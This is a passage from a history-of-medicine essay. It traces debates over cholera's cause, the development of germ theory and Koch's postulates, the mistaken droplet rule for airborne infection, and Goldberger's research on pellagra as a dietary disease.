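Walton blamed the limestone in the ground, and John Lea of Cincinnati made this into a general theory that cholera needed water containing lime and magnesia. *John Lea's Geological Theory for Cholera* quotes his claim of 1850 that no well-attested death had occurred among people who drank only rain water. Lea also recommended boiled water, which was excellent advice because boiling kills the cholera bacterium. But boiling hard water also removes some of its lime, so even if nobody who boiled their water had caught cholera, Lea could not have learned from this that he had the wrong cause. *Epidemic Influences, and the Duties of the Medical Profession* disputed his theory, citing reports of cholera on Mississippi plantations that used only rain water. If the reports were accurate,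 they refuted Lea but not Snow, because people could still catch cholera from each other's hands or from a rain barrel that someone had contaminated.

### Why capable people disagreed

Farr took Snow's theory seriously, but he had one of his own that fitted the data very well. In the 1849 figures he found that cholera was worst in low-lying parts of London and became less deadly with height, according to the formula

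*C* = *C*′ (*e*′ + *a*) / (*e* + *a*)

Here *C* and *C*′ are the deaths per 10,000 people in two places, *e* and *e*′ are their heights in feet above the high-water mark of the Thames, and *a* is 12.8. If mortality is 174 at river level, for example, it should be 174 × 12.8 / 82.8, or about 27, at 70 feet. Eyler gives Farr's comparison with the real figures:

| Height in feet | Deaths per 10,000, formula | Deaths per 10,000, observed |
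|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 177 |
| 10 | 99 | 102 |
| 30 | 53 | 65 |
| 50 | 34 | 34 |
| 70 | 27 | 27 |
| 90 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 |
| 350 | 6 | 7 |

Farr thought that rotting matter on the banks of the Thames gave off vapours that were thickest near the river and thinned steadily uphill. The medical officer of Liverpool then grouped that city's districts by height and reported that they fitted the law too. In 1852 nobody had evidence as precise for Snow's theory.

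Snow replied that height was a confounder, because people in low districts drank the most contaminated water. He listed places where height and water did not go together. High towns such as Merthyr Tydfil had suffered severely. Bethlehem Hospital and two prisons stood on low ground in the middle of the epidemic, but they had deep wells and almost escaped. Brixton, at 56 feet, lost 55 people per 10,000, although Farr's formula gives about 32 for that height. South London in 1854 was even better evidence, because most of the people who received clean Lambeth water lived in the lowest parts of the city, and few of them died.

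The Board of Health, the central government's public health body, set up a committee of five eminent physicians, including Farr and Simon, to study the 1854 epidemic. The investigators measured temperature, air pressure, wind, rainfall and ozone, and inspected 800 houses around Broad Street. The report had a 352-page appendix. In 1855 the committee wrote of Snow's explanation of the Broad Street outbreak, "we see no reason to adopt this belief". It objected that nobody had shown that cholera evacuations had entered the well, or that people who drank from it suffered more than neighbours who drank from other sources. Both criticisms were fair given what the committee knew, and the parish inquiry later addressed much of each.

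The committee was more impressed by the evidence from South London, but it could accept that evidence without accepting Snow's theory. Its members thought that an unknown ferment travelled about during epidemics and made poison from filth in air or water. On this view, dirty water could cause cholera even if no patient's evacuations had entered it, so Lambeth's customers should have done better. On the whole, the committee still attributed the distribution of cholera "less to the water than to the air". Coleman argues that proving water mattered could no longer decide between the theories, because both predicted it. The Broad Street cesspool was much better evidence for choosing between them, because the same filth had done little harm until someone in the house had cholera.

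Arthur Hill Hassall, the committee's microscopist, found "myriads of vibriones", tiny moving organisms, in every drop of every cholera stool he examined, including some perfectly fresh ones. He found very few in healthy stools. He considered whether the organisms caused the disease, but decided that the diseased gut gave them ideal conditions to multiply. The anatomist Filippo Pacini saw them in Florence in the same year and concluded that they were the cause, about thirty years before Robert Koch's work on the cholera bacillus.

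"Vibriones" was a name for many kinds of small moving organism, and Hassall had often found some in dirty water. The committee's chemist had also collected some from the air of a ward full of cholera patients, though none from a half-full ward or an empty one. An organism that swarms in the sick may be a cause of the disease or a result of it, and Hassall could not have learned which by examining more stools.

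Doctors also had evidence that seemed to refute Snow directly. In 1864 Parkes recalled that during the 1832 epidemic men had tasted and even drunk cholera evacuations without falling ill, and that the women who washed patients' clothes had not suffered much. We now know that stomach acid kills many of the bacteria, so a person can swallow some and stay well. Parkes also complained, wrongly, that Snow thought cholera entered the body only through water. Snow had written about soiled hands and food since 1849. He did deny that people could inhale the disease, and many colleagues found this too dogmatic.

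Historians still disagree about how well Snow reasoned. Eyler calls him a "premature reductionist" who ignored contrary evidence, and thinks Farr was more open-minded. Paneth and colleagues admire Snow for making claims that could easily have turned out to be false. If the brewery workers had drunk from the Broad Street pump and stayed healthy, that would have seriously weakened his theory, so he went to find out what they drank. The committee's theory allowed for almost any pattern of deaths. Both assessments of Snow can be right, because he looked hard for places where his theory might fail but was too quick to dismiss cases he couldn't explain.

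Sutherland thought the disagreement had little practical importance, because everyone now wanted cleaner water. But someone who blamed vapours had reason to spend money covering the streets of Soho with lime, as the authorities did, and no reason to stop nurses carrying cholera from patients to food.

### The East London outbreak of 1866

Snow died in 1858, and his obituary in the *Lancet* did not mention cholera. By then Farr agreed that water spread the disease, but he still thought the poison mostly entered through the lungs. He suggested that foul water gave off vapour from taps and cisterns in every room, and nobody had shown in South London that people had to drink the water to catch cholera.

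Cholera came back in 1866 and killed more than 5,000 people in London. Farr saw from the early returns that deaths were concentrated among customers of the East London Waterworks Company. He published this and pressed for an investigation. Officials found that the company had been illegally pumping water from a reservoir at Old Ford, which it claimed it no longer used, and that sewage from West Ham had contaminated the reservoir.

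In his report Farr passed quickly over age, weather, income and crowding. Mortality had been extremely high only in the East London Company's area, especially among people who received the Old Ford water. The outbreak had also risen and fallen differently from those elsewhere in London and in earlier years. Farr thought it ended suddenly because the company had changed its supply once the deaths became public. He now concluded that the discharges of cholera patients spread the disease. He thought personal contact, air and sewer vapour might together have caused up to five deaths per 10,000 people across London, and he attributed the rest to water.

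Farr could have explained the new figures without accepting this conclusion, because vapour from the taps could have followed the company's pipes too. But he had also changed his mind about the nature of the poison. In the 1840s he had followed the chemist Justus Liebig and thought of it as a lifeless ferment. By 1866 he was citing Louis Pasteur on fermentation and Pacini on the particles in cholera stools, and Eyler thinks this was instrumental in his conversion. An agent that multiplied in the gut was much easier to believe in once biologists were describing things that behaved that way. However, Farr never accepted that his elevation law was a coincidence, and he included a modified version in the 1866 report.

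## How germ theory was built

When Farr accepted in 1866 that water spread cholera, nobody had yet proved that a particular microbe caused a major human disease. Robert Koch, a German doctor, did so for tuberculosis in 1882. He relied on two centuries of work by people who were often studying something else, such as pepper water, silkworms or sour milk.

### Pepper water and silkworms

Leeuwenhoek soaked pepper in water to find out why it tastes hot, and in 1676 he told the Royal Society that the water was full of tiny animals. He kept his best methods secret, so it mattered that Robert Hooke, who did experiments for the society, saw them too. In 1683 Leeuwenhoek described more in scrapings from his own teeth. He had shown that invisible living things exist and that some of them live in people. But he was healthy, so finding them in his mouth gave nobody a reason to connect them with disease.

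In 1835 Agostino Bassi, an Italian farmer who had trained in law, showed that a fungus caused muscardine, a disease that was killing silkworms. Dead worms were covered in white powder, and after many years of experiments Bassi showed that this powder was the fungus and that it gave the disease to healthy worms. *Pathological Investigations*, an unsigned book review from 1840, adds that the fungus stayed infectious for up to three years and could travel on the eggs of diseased worms. Kircher had guessed that a living thing could cause a contagious disease, and Bassi showed that it could, though only in an insect.

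Jacob Henle, a young anatomist in Berlin, argued in a book that human contagions are alive. He reasoned that a tiny amount of contagious matter can start an epidemic, so the matter must multiply, and as far as anyone knew only living things did that. A little yeast can likewise ferment a lot of sugar, and Charles Cagniard-Latour and Theodor Schwann had recently found that yeast is alive. Diseases such as measles also follow a regular timetable, as they would if a parasite were growing through fixed stages. Henle thought that miasma and contagion were the same parasite, which people could pick up from the environment or from a patient.

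The reviewer thought this was a strong reason to look for parasites, but objected that silkworms are very unlike people and that nobody had seen such parasites in any human epidemic. Henle knew that even seeing them would not be enough. Ross and Woodward (2016), in *Koch's postulates*, quote his warning that an organism found in every patient might simply be living there. To settle the matter, someone would have to separate the organism from the fluid around it and test each alone, which Henle said nobody could do. Hassall faced the same problem fourteen years later with the vibriones in cholera stools.

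### The swan-necked flask

The chemist Louis Pasteur began publishing on fermentation in 1857. Liebig held that a ferment was decaying matter whose decay spread to the sugar around it. Pasteur found that a specific microbe causes the fermentation that sours milk, and that it differs from the yeast that makes alcohol. He then grew yeast in a solution of sugar, an ammonium salt and yeast ash, with none of the decaying matter that Liebig's theory required. Henle had argued that ferments and contagions are alike, so Pasteur's evidence that particular microbes cause particular chemical changes made it easier to believe that each disease had its own microbe.

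Many naturalists still thought that microbes could arise spontaneously in rotting matter. If they did, the microbes in a sick body might be a product of the disease, and keeping other microbes out would do little good. Schwann had boiled broth and let in only air that had passed through a very hot tube, and the broth stayed clear. Believers in spontaneous generation replied that the heat had destroyed something in the air that life needs.

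Pasteur answered them in the early 1860s with an experiment that used ordinary air:

1. He put sugared yeast water in a glass flask.
2. He softened the neck in a flame and drew it out into a long, thin S-shaped curve, leaving the end open.
3. He boiled the liquid until steam came out of the end, then let it cool. Unheated air flowed back in, but its dust stuck in the damp bends of the neck.
4. He waited. The liquid stayed clear for months.
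5. He snapped the neck off some flasks, and microbes appeared within days. They also appeared when he tilted a flask so that the liquid ran into the bend and back.

The microbes came from the dust. The rival explanation was that nothing grew without dust because heat had spoiled the air or the liquid. But the air that came back in was unheated, and the same boiled liquid readily supported life once dust could reach it.

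This conclusion was correct, but Pasteur was lucky in his choice of liquid. In 1863 his opponent Félix Pouchet and two colleagues took flasks of boiled hay infusion into the Pyrenees, and microbes grew in the flasks even in clean mountain air. Pasteur blamed careless technique. In 1876 the botanist Ferdinand Cohn showed that a bacillus common on hay forms spores, a dormant stage that can survive boiling. If Pasteur had filled his swan-necked flasks with hay infusion, some would probably have gone cloudy with the necks intact.

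### Lister's amputations

Surgeons knew that a broken bone usually healed if the skin was whole, but that the wound often rotted if the bone had come through. Many blamed the oxygen in the air, which no dressing could keep out. Joseph Lister, a surgeon in Glasgow, read Pasteur and realised that if the danger was living things in the dust, a dressing that killed them should be enough, even if it let air in.

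In 1865 Lister began to treat such wounds with carbolic acid, which the town of Carlisle was using on its sewage. He later published the results of amputations in his wards:

| Years | Amputations | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1864 and 1866, before antiseptic treatment | 35 | 16 | 46% |
| 1867–1869, with antiseptic treatment | 40 | 6 | 15% |

If the treatment had made no difference, chance would produce a gap this wide less than one time in a hundred. But Lister was comparing different years, so Klein's objection to Semmelweis applied to his comparison too. The risk of an amputation also depends on which limb the surgeon removes and why, and with so few patients the mix of cases could easily have changed.

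Lister's advantage over Semmelweis was a theory from which he could work out what else to disinfect. He applied carbolic acid to instruments, stitches and the surgeon's hands as well as to wounds. Because of the theory, he also sprayed the acid into the air of the operating room for years, which was unpleasant and did little good. In 1890 he said he was ashamed of having recommended the spray.

### Koch's anthrax transfers

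Anthrax kills sheep and cattle, and sometimes the people who handle them. The French physician Casimir Davaine found rod-shaped bacteria in the blood of infected animals and transmitted the disease by injecting that blood. His critics pointed out that animals caught anthrax in barren pastures where no living contagion should survive, and that blood with no visible rods could also transmit it. Davaine's injections also contained everything else in the blood, so some other substance might have killed the animals.

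Koch took up the problem as a district doctor in Wöllstein, a small town in Prussia. Henle had been one of his teachers. According to an account quoted in *Wanted, an Anthrax vaccine*, Koch worked in his own rooms by a petroleum lamp, without a laboratory or a library. His paper of 1876 describes work that went roughly as follows:

1. He put infected blood into a small cut on a mouse. At first he used the ear, but the mice rubbed and licked it clean, so he moved to the base of the tail, which they could not reach.
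2. When the mouse died, he took material from its spleen, which was full of rods, and put it into a second mouse. He went on in this way through a series of twenty mice. Each died of anthrax with the same rods in its body.
3. He put a speck of infected spleen in a drop of clear fluid from the eye of an ox and kept it warm under the microscope. The rods grew into long threads, and bead-like spores formed inside them.
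4. He moved a little of this growth to a fresh drop, then from that drop to another, up to eight times.
5. He put spores from the drops into healthy mice, which died of anthrax.

The main rival explanation was that a soluble poison in the blood caused the disease and the bacteria were merely present. If each transfer carried over a thousandth of the previous mouse's infected material, then after twenty transfers the last mouse would receive one part in 10⁶⁰ of the original. A drop of blood contains only about 10²¹ molecules, so none of the original poison would be left.

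That rules out a poison that is only passed along, but not one that makes the sick body produce more of it. The drops of eye fluid rule out the second kind, since they contained no living mouse to make the poison. If each of eight transfers carried over a thousandth of the material, there would be about one chance in a thousand that a single original molecule remained.

Koch also needed to show that other material didn't give mice anthrax. Ross and Woodward quote his account of inoculating mice with decaying blood from healthy animals, with a bacillus whose spores looked just like those of anthrax, and with Cohn's hay bacillus. None of these caused the disease. The spores also resolved the objections of both of Davaine's critics, because they could lie in a barren field for a long time and were present in the blood that seemed to have no bacteria.

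Koch later found that repeated transfers could reveal a poison as well as a microbe. *Wool-Sorters Disease*, a digest in a nineteenth-century journal, reports that he injected mice with putrid blood. Some died within hours, but the bacteria had not spread through their bodies and their blood did not harm other mice, so a poison had killed them. About a third of the mice developed a different illness, which Koch passed through seventeen animals with a tenth of a drop of blood each time.

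Some readers still doubted that the bacillus caused anthrax. The 1881 note *Experiments Regarding Anthrax* describes how the French veterinarian Henri Toussaint treated infected blood with heat and carbolic acid until the bacilli were dead, then injected it into sheep, which became immune. The writer took this as evidence against the bacterial theory, because the blood still had an effect without living bacilli. This was a sensible inference for someone who did not know that dead bacteria can make an animal immune.

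### Tuberculosis and cholera

Koch judged by eye that his drops contained only anthrax. This was risky because one stray cell in a liquid soon multiplies and mixes with the rest. On a solid surface, each cell stays where it lands and grows into a separate colony, so a researcher can pick out just one. Koch first used slices of boiled potato and then gelatin, a method he described in 1881.

Tuberculosis was a much harder problem than anthrax. The bacteria are tiny, their waxy coat keeps out ordinary dyes, and they grow very slowly. In *The etiology of tuberculosis*, Koch (1882) says the disease caused a seventh of all human deaths. Others had already shown that it could pass to animals. Koch stained tissue with methylene blue and an alkali, then added a brown dye, which replaced the blue everywhere except in the tubercle bacilli. The only other bacteria he knew of that stayed blue were those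 of leprosy.

Gelatin melts at body temperature, so Koch grew the bacteria on blood serum set into a firm jelly, on which he put specks of diseased lung. Colonies became visible to the naked eye only in the second week, and anything that appeared in the first few days was contamination. He obtained fifteen pure cultures from guinea pigs that he had infected with material from apes, cattle and people. Passing through a guinea pig might have changed the bacteria, so he also grew some directly from patients and from animals that had caught the disease naturally. All the cultures looked alike.

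Koch then put the cultures into healthy animals. Ross and Woodward count thirteen such experiments on about ten species. For one of them, Koch first kept the bacilli growing on fresh jelly for 113 days. The inoculated animals developed tuberculosis, and those that received more bacilli had more tubercles, the small lumps that mark the disease. The control animals lived under the same conditions and stayed healthy. Koch had done the experiment that Henle thought impossible, and had done it for tuberculosis, one of the most common causes of death in Europe.

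In 1883 and 1884 Koch found a comma-shaped bacillus in cholera patients in Egypt and India, but none of the animals he tried to infect caught the disease, so he turned to accidental infections in people. People who washed the linen of cholera patients often fell ill, and one community had an epidemic after someone washed such linen in its water supply. Koch argued that the linen held the bacilli in almost pure form, which made these cases as conclusive as a deliberate experiment. That claim was too strong, because the linen also carried everything else that had left the patient's gut, but the cases were still good evidence, especially alongside Snow's work on how cholera spread.

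### Koch's postulates

Students now learn Koch's method as a set of "postulates". Gradmann (2008) points out that it was Koch's colleague Friedrich Löffler who wrote them down as steps, in 1884, and that Koch often varied his own procedure. In their usual form they tell a researcher to do the following:

1. Find the microbe in every case of the disease.
2. Check that it does not occur in other diseases, or harmlessly in healthy people.
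3. Isolate it, grow it in pure culture through repeated transfers, put it into a healthy animal, and see whether the animal gets the disease.

Some textbooks add a fourth step, which is to recover the same microbe from the animal.

Ross and Woodward explain why the third step matters most. On their account, *C* causes *E* if and only if some possible intervention on *C* would be followed by a change in *E* or in how often it happens. An intervention changes *C* without changing anything else that could affect *E*. Koch made sure he was injecting only the bacteria by growing them in pure culture.

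On this view, the first two steps depend on the assumptions that only one microbe causes the disease and that this microbe causes no other disease. If the assumptions are true, they save a lot of work, because a single case of the disease without the microbe rules out that microbe. If they are false, a researcher may rule out a real cause. For example, any of several bacteria and viruses can cause pneumonia, and none of them would pass the first step.

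Healthy carriers are exceptions to the second rule. By the 1890s Koch and others had found cholera bacilli in people who were not ill. In 1892 Max von Pettenkofer, a Munich hygienist who rejected Koch's theory, drank a culture of the bacilli and had little more than diarrhoea. He thought this counted against the bacillus as the cause of cholera, but a microbe can cause a disease without making everyone it infects ill.

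Other microbes fail at the third step because they do not grow in culture. Gerhard Armauer Hansen saw the leprosy bacillus in 1873, but generations of researchers failed to grow it outside a living body. Viruses multiply only inside living cells. *From monocausality to systems thinking* describes how viruses led the American virologist Thomas Rivers to call for revised rules in the 1930s. Leprosy also had no good animal model until researchers infected armadillos around 1970. Koch accepted that leprosy was bacterial without such a model. He considered animal experiments the best proof of a cause but not the only one.

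### One cause for every case

In *Causes of disease and causes of death*, the philosopher K. Codell Carter (1997) argues that looking for a single necessary cause was itself a new idea. In his account, doctors in the early nineteenth century looked for whatever had been sufficient to make a particular patient ill. They might blame one woman's childbed fever on a chill and another's on grief. By the end of the century, researchers were looking for something that all cases of a disease shared.

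A necessary cause is more useful to find because removing it prevents every case, while removing one of Braun's thirty causes of childbed fever would prevent only some. Carter argues that before researchers could look for a necessary cause, they had to define diseases by their causes, as Semmelweis did, rather than by symptoms or bodily damage.

Carter's main example after Semmelweis is Carl Mayrhofer, who became Braun's assistant in Vienna in 1862. Braun asked him to investigate childbed fever and offered to pay for the work. *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the rise of germ theory* says Mayrhofer saw nothing at first because the clinic's microscope was too weak. With a better one, he found moving organisms, which he called vibrions, in the discharges of more than a hundred sick and dead women.

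Mayrhofer injected fluid containing vibrions into rabbits that had just given birth, and the rabbits died with damage like that in the women. He then grew vibrions in a solution of sugar and ammonia, filtered them to remove the products of decay, and injected them, with the same result. This was roughly Henle's experiment, nearly twenty years before Koch's paper on tuberculosis. By 1865 Mayrhofer held that vibrions caused every case of childbed fever and that they usually arrived on the examining finger. Braun thought that germs came mainly through the air. Mayrhofer never mentioned Semmelweis in print, perhaps because Braun controlled his career.

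Other researchers objected that healthy women had vibrions too. H. Fischer reported this from Berlin in 1864. Four years later David Haussmann found them in healthy mothers sooner after birth than Mayrhofer had, and many people thought this refuted Mayrhofer. Carter replies that it could not, because Mayrhofer had called vibrions a necessary but not sufficient cause and had himself reported finding them in some healthy women.

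Carter is right about the logic, but an organism that lives in both sick and healthy women may still be harmless. Mayrhofer's case therefore depended on his rabbit injections. The most common of his vibrions could swim, whereas the streptococcus that caused many of the worst cases cannot, so he had probably picked out the wrong organism. He had only liquid cultures, so he could easily have injected several kinds of organism at once. Several kinds of bacteria can cause childbed fever, so his claim that it has one necessary cause was also false unless "vibrions" covers them all.

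The idea also had precedents. Doctors had long believed that only smallpox gives people smallpox, and Henle wrote in 1840 that the infectious matter was always the same for each specific disease. Carter's thesis works best for diseases whose symptoms vary a lot. Doctors had regarded several forms of tuberculosis as separate diseases, for example, until Koch found the same bacillus in all of them.

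### Lenses, dyes, agar and money

Koch needed tools and materials that Henle could not have produced by thought alone in 1840. Ernst Abbe, a physicist working with the Zeiss company, designed an oil-immersion lens that made small bacteria much clearer. The dyes Koch used to stain bacteria came from a chemical industry that made them for cloth. Fanny Angelina Hesse cooked with agar, a seaweed jelly that stays firm at body temperature, and suggested it to her husband Walther, who was working with Koch. In 1882 Koch mentioned agar only briefly and preferred his serum, but agar soon became the standard medium for growing bacteria. A modern review, *Robert Koch*, credits Koch with both the lens and the agar, an example of how easily a famous person gets credit for other people's inventions.

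Hospitals supplied patients and corpses, as they had for Semmelweis. Journals let researchers build on the work of people they had never met. In 1875 Felix Victor Birch-Hirschfeld published a review of research on bacteria in infectious disease, citing 86 papers, 46 of them on infected wounds. Carter shows that Koch relied heavily on this review for his study of wound infections three years later. The review discussed Mayrhofer, whom Koch did not mention.

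The German state also paid for much of the work. In *The Tubercle Parasite*, an 1882 letter to the London *Times*, Tyndall explains that Koch's anthrax research had won him a post at the Imperial Health Department in Berlin. The government then sent Koch abroad to study cholera.

Koch's anthrax work is the best evidence for individual talent, because he did it at home, before he had the post, the solid media or the new lens. A less skilled doctor in the same town would probably have achieved nothing. But Koch started from the rods Davaine had described and a question he may well have learned from Henle, and he took his results to Cohn's institute in Breslau to convince the experts. He would have had far less chance of success in 1776, when nobody had seen the rods or shown that a microbe could cause any disease.

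### Was there a bacteriological revolution?

Porter (1999), in *From Pasteur to Penicillin*, considers bacteriology one of the few true revolutions in medicine, and the pace of discovery supports this view. Between 1876 and 1894 researchers identified the bacteria that cause anthrax, gonorrhoea, typhoid, tuberculosis, cholera, diphtheria, tetanus and plague. By the mid-1890s doctors could treat diphtheria with an antitoxin developed directly from this research.

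In *Spreading Germs*, Michael Worboys studies what British doctors did with these ideas and describes a much slower process. Surgeons, vets and public health officers each had their own version of germ theory and fitted it to what they already did. Many thought of germs as seeds that needed the right soil, so they could accept bacteria and still blame filth or a weak constitution for disease. Hardy, in *Methods of outbreak investigation in the "Era of Bacteriology" 1880-1920*, found that British epidemiologists similarly kept investigating outbreaks by observation and deduction, much as Snow had, and refused to depend mainly on the laboratory.

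Historians have since partly accepted this view. *James F. Stark, The Making of Modern Anthrax, 1875–1920*, a review of two later books, says that the revolution has "evaporated" as a single event, and that part of what Koch's school did was give scientific backing to older ideas of contagion. The reviewer adds that few historians would deny that fundamental change took place. The change was slow, varied from place to place and was never complete.

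The two sides are partly measuring different things, since researchers discovered causes quickly but practice changed slowly. Other people could learn Koch's methods, so the speed of discovery is not evidence that a few geniuses did it all. Löffler used these methods on diphtheria, and Kitasato Shibasaburō, a Japanese researcher in Koch's laboratory, used them to grow the tetanus bacillus.

### The mistake about air

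Germ theory also helped to create a mistake that lasted into the 2020s. Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, argued in *The Sources and Modes of Infection* (1910) that most infections spread by contact or by droplets sprayed at close range, and that infection through the air was rare. His view was a reasonable reaction to centuries of belief in miasma. He also had a practical motive, because people who believed disease floated in the air might not bother to wash their hands.

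His view became the rule that most respiratory infections travel in large droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two. Health authorities treated only a few diseases, such as tuberculosis and measles, as airborne. They usually drew the line between droplets and airborne particles at a diameter of 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

The main evidence for the rule was that people near a patient were the most likely to catch the disease. But small floating particles are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, just as smoke is thickest near a smoker. Either route could therefore explain why people nearby were infected most often.

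Simple physics could have exposed the problem with the 5-micrometre line. George Stokes published the necessary formula in 1851. A small sphere falls through still air at a speed of

*v* = *ρgd*² / 18*μ*

where *ρ* is its density, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *d* is its diameter and *μ* is the viscosity of air. For drops of water that start 1.5 metres above the floor, it gives these times:

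| Diameter in micrometres | Time to reach the floor |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5 seconds |
| 20 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 8 minutes |
| 5 | 33 minutes |

The rule classed droplets above 5 micrometres as "large", yet a 10-micrometre droplet can float for minutes, and longer if the air is moving or the droplet dries out and shrinks. The American engineer William Wells worked out in the 1930s that the dividing line was nearer 100 micrometres. The figure of 5 probably came from research on which particles reach the deepest part of the lung, where tuberculosis takes hold. Later writers seem to have mistaken it for the size at which droplets start to fall quickly. Aerosol scientists knew the physics, but they did not write the rules for hospitals.

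When COVID-19 appeared, the World Health Organization (WHO) applied the droplet rule. *WHO clarifies terminology for air-transmitted pathogens* (Medical Xpress, 2024) reports that in early 2020 the WHO and other experts said the virus was spreading in droplets from coughs and sneezes. That March, one singer at a choir rehearsal in Washington State apparently infected 52 of the 60 others. Falling droplets could hardly have reached so many people. In July 2020, 239 scientists backed an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. Defenders of the rule answered that COVID-19 spread much less easily than measles and mostly between close contacts. According to CIDRAP's *Global health groups propose new terminology for pathogens*, the WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were reluctant to use "airborne" well into the pandemic.

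The WHO brought the disputing experts together in November 2021, and they took more than two years to agree on terms. WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024) drops the distinction between droplets and aerosols. It refers instead to "infectious respiratory particles", which come in a continuous range of sizes. People can inhale them at short or long range, or the particles can land directly on the mouth, nose or eyes. Four public health agencies, including the CDC, endorsed the terms.

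The experts did not agree on everything, and the report left the WHO's advice on preventing infection unchanged until there was more research. In the United States, a committee of outside experts was revising the CDC's hospital guidance on the same question, but the government disbanded the committee in 2025 before it had finished.

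## Pellagra and stomach ulcers, two errors after germ theory

By 1900 doctors knew that microbes cause many diseases, but they still had to work out which diseases those were. In the 1910s many physicians in the American South thought that pellagra was an infection, when the cause was a poor diet. A few decades later most specialists blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress and missed the main cause, a bacterium.

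### Corn without the alkali

Pellagra usually begins with a rash and diarrhoea and can end in dementia and death. People get it when they lack niacin, a B vitamin that the body can also make from an amino acid in milk, meat and eggs. Corn contains niacin, but in a bound form that people can't absorb unless they cook the corn with an alkali. Indigenous American cooks used wood ash, lime or ground sea shells, depending on where they lived, and pellagra was rare among them even where corn was the main food. Levy reports that when ethnographers asked the cooks why they did this, the cooks often had no answer except that it was their custom. Alkali also loosens the tough skins of the kernels, so the first cooks to use it may simply have wanted a softer dough.

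Corn reached Europe soon after the Spanish arrived in the Americas, but without the custom of adding alkali. The practice was causally opaque, like the preparation of bitter manioc, so nobody who took corn home had a particular reason to take the ash as well. A cook who left it out still got a good meal, and the family fell ill only after eating little else for months. In a commentary for the James Lind Library, Alfredo Morabia (2006) says that the Spanish doctor Gaspar Casal first identified pellagra in 1735, among peasants. It later became common in Italy, and after 1906 it spread quickly through the southern United States. *Public Health Service Discovers Cause and Cure of Pellagra* (1915) reports 75,000 American cases that year, with at least 7,500 deaths.

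### Why doctors suspected a germ

Italian authorities linked pellagra to corn early and banned the sale of spoiled corn in the eighteenth century. According to *Theories as to Pellagra* (1916), scientists there disagreed about whether mould on the corn poisoned people or a parasite carried by the corn infected them. Both camps were right that corn was involved, but they were looking for something harmful in it, and pellagra was caused by a nutrient missing from people's diets.

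The American evidence seemed to favour infection. Many early cases occurred among people living close together in asylums, orphanages and prisons. The Thompson-McFadden Commission, a privately funded group of researchers, went from house to house in the cotton-mill districts of South Carolina and concluded that diet had nothing to do with the disease. Distillations' *Joseph Goldberger's Filth Parties* (2020) reports that pellagra was much more common in neighbourhoods with bad sewers, and that having neighbours with pellagra was the best predictor of getting it.

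Cholera behaves this way, but here poverty was a confounder. Families without sewers were poor, and poor families lived mostly on cornmeal, molasses and fatty dried pork. Neighbours also tended to eat the same things, because many mills paid workers in tokens accepted only at the company store, which sold little else.

Researchers had found the bacteria behind one major disease after another since 1876, so it was reasonable to expect one behind pellagra. Page (1916), in *The Cause of Pellagra and Treatment Suggestions*, wrote that most physicians with experience of pellagra favoured a germ. Page had seen an organism with a corkscrew movement in patients' stools, which was no better evidence than Hassall's vibriones in cholera. *Prevention and Control Strategies for Non-Communicable Disease* reports evidence against infection, which was that the microbiologist Claude Lavinder had failed to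 pass pellagra to animals or human volunteers. But Koch had failed to give cholera to animals, so doctors who believed in a pellagra germ did not have to abandon the idea because of Lavinder's results.

### The nurses who stayed well

The US Public Health Service put Joseph Goldberger, a doctor with long experience of infectious diseases, in charge of its pellagra investigations in 1914. *The Etiology of Pellagra* (Goldberger, 1914) relied largely on remarks that other doctors had published or made to him. Several asylum doctors had mentioned that their nurses and attendants never caught the disease, and Goldberger inferred from this that it was not contagious.

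At the asylum in Jackson, Mississippi, one inmate had developed pellagra after 15 years there and another after 20, so the cause was evidently inside the building. But as far as Goldberger could learn, none of the 126 nurses and attendants who had worked there for one to five years had fallen ill. Near Venice, nuns and other staff cared for 300 to 500 patients at a time without catching it. Many nurses lived on the wards. If pellagra were contagious, Goldberger argued, the only explanation would be that it took 10 to 20 years to develop.

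Goldberger thought food explained the difference. At some asylums the staff seemed to eat what the inmates ate, which he admitted looked like a fatal objection. He answered that nurses took the best and most varied portions for themselves and could buy extra food elsewhere. This is plausible, but staff and inmates differed in many other ways, including their general health. The paper is stronger as an argument against contagion than for diet. The dietary explanation did gain some support from research on beriberi, another disease that many had thought infectious, which had recently been traced to a diet of polished rice.

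### Changing the diet

Goldberger then tested the idea in two orphanages in Jackson, which had seen 79 and 130 cases in the summer of 1914, and in two wards of the Georgia State Sanitarium. The children and patients got much more milk, eggs, beans and peas, and less corn. He asked the orphanages not to improve their poor hygiene, so that nobody could credit cleanliness for the results. Morabia gives the figures for people who had already had pellagra and whom the researchers followed for about a year:

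| Group | People | Recurrences |
|---|---|---|
| First orphanage, new diet | 67 | 0 |
| Second orphanage, new diet | 105 | 1 |
| Georgia asylum, new diet | 72 | 0 |
| Georgia asylum, usual diet | 32 | 15 |

None of the 168 orphans who had not had pellagra before developed it either.

The orphanages had no control group, so Goldberger compared them with similar institutions, where 58 to 75 per cent of pellagra patients relapsed. The asylum allowed a direct comparison because he had been given only two wards and the others kept their old food. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since even if only one patient in ten would normally have relapsed, the chance of no relapses among 72 patients would be about one in 2,000.

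Morabia points out that because Goldberger cut down the corn as well as adding other foods, the trial could not refute the old theory that spoiled corn caused pellagra. The trial did show that people could prevent the disease by changing what they ate, whichever part of the change mattered.

When the study ended, the asylum patients went back to their previous diet, and 40 per cent of those in the study developed pellagra. Semmelweis had made the same kind of check with Breit's months in the first clinic. The result was strong evidence, but returning the patients to the old diet is hard to defend, because by then Goldberger had good reason to expect that it would make people ill.

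### The prison experiment

Goldberger next tried to cause pellagra in healthy people. He chose the Rankin prison farm near Jackson, which had no history of the disease. Governor Earl Brewer offered convicts a pardon for taking part, and chose 12 white men from a surplus of volunteers. Goldberger wanted white men because they seemed the least susceptible, which would make a positive result more convincing.

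The men lived under guard in a screened house about 500 feet from the other prisoners. From 19 April to 31 October 1915 they ate cornmeal, white flour, rice, syrup, pork fat, sweet potatoes and a few green vegetables, with no milk, eggs, lean meat or beans. Goldberger and Wheeler report in *Experimental Pellagra in the Human Subject Brought About by a Restricted Diet* that one man left because of a prostate complaint and six of the other 11 developed pellagra. According to the Office of NIH History's *Goldberger and the "Pellagra Germ"*, independent skin specialists made the diagnosis, so the result did not depend on Goldberger's own judgement.

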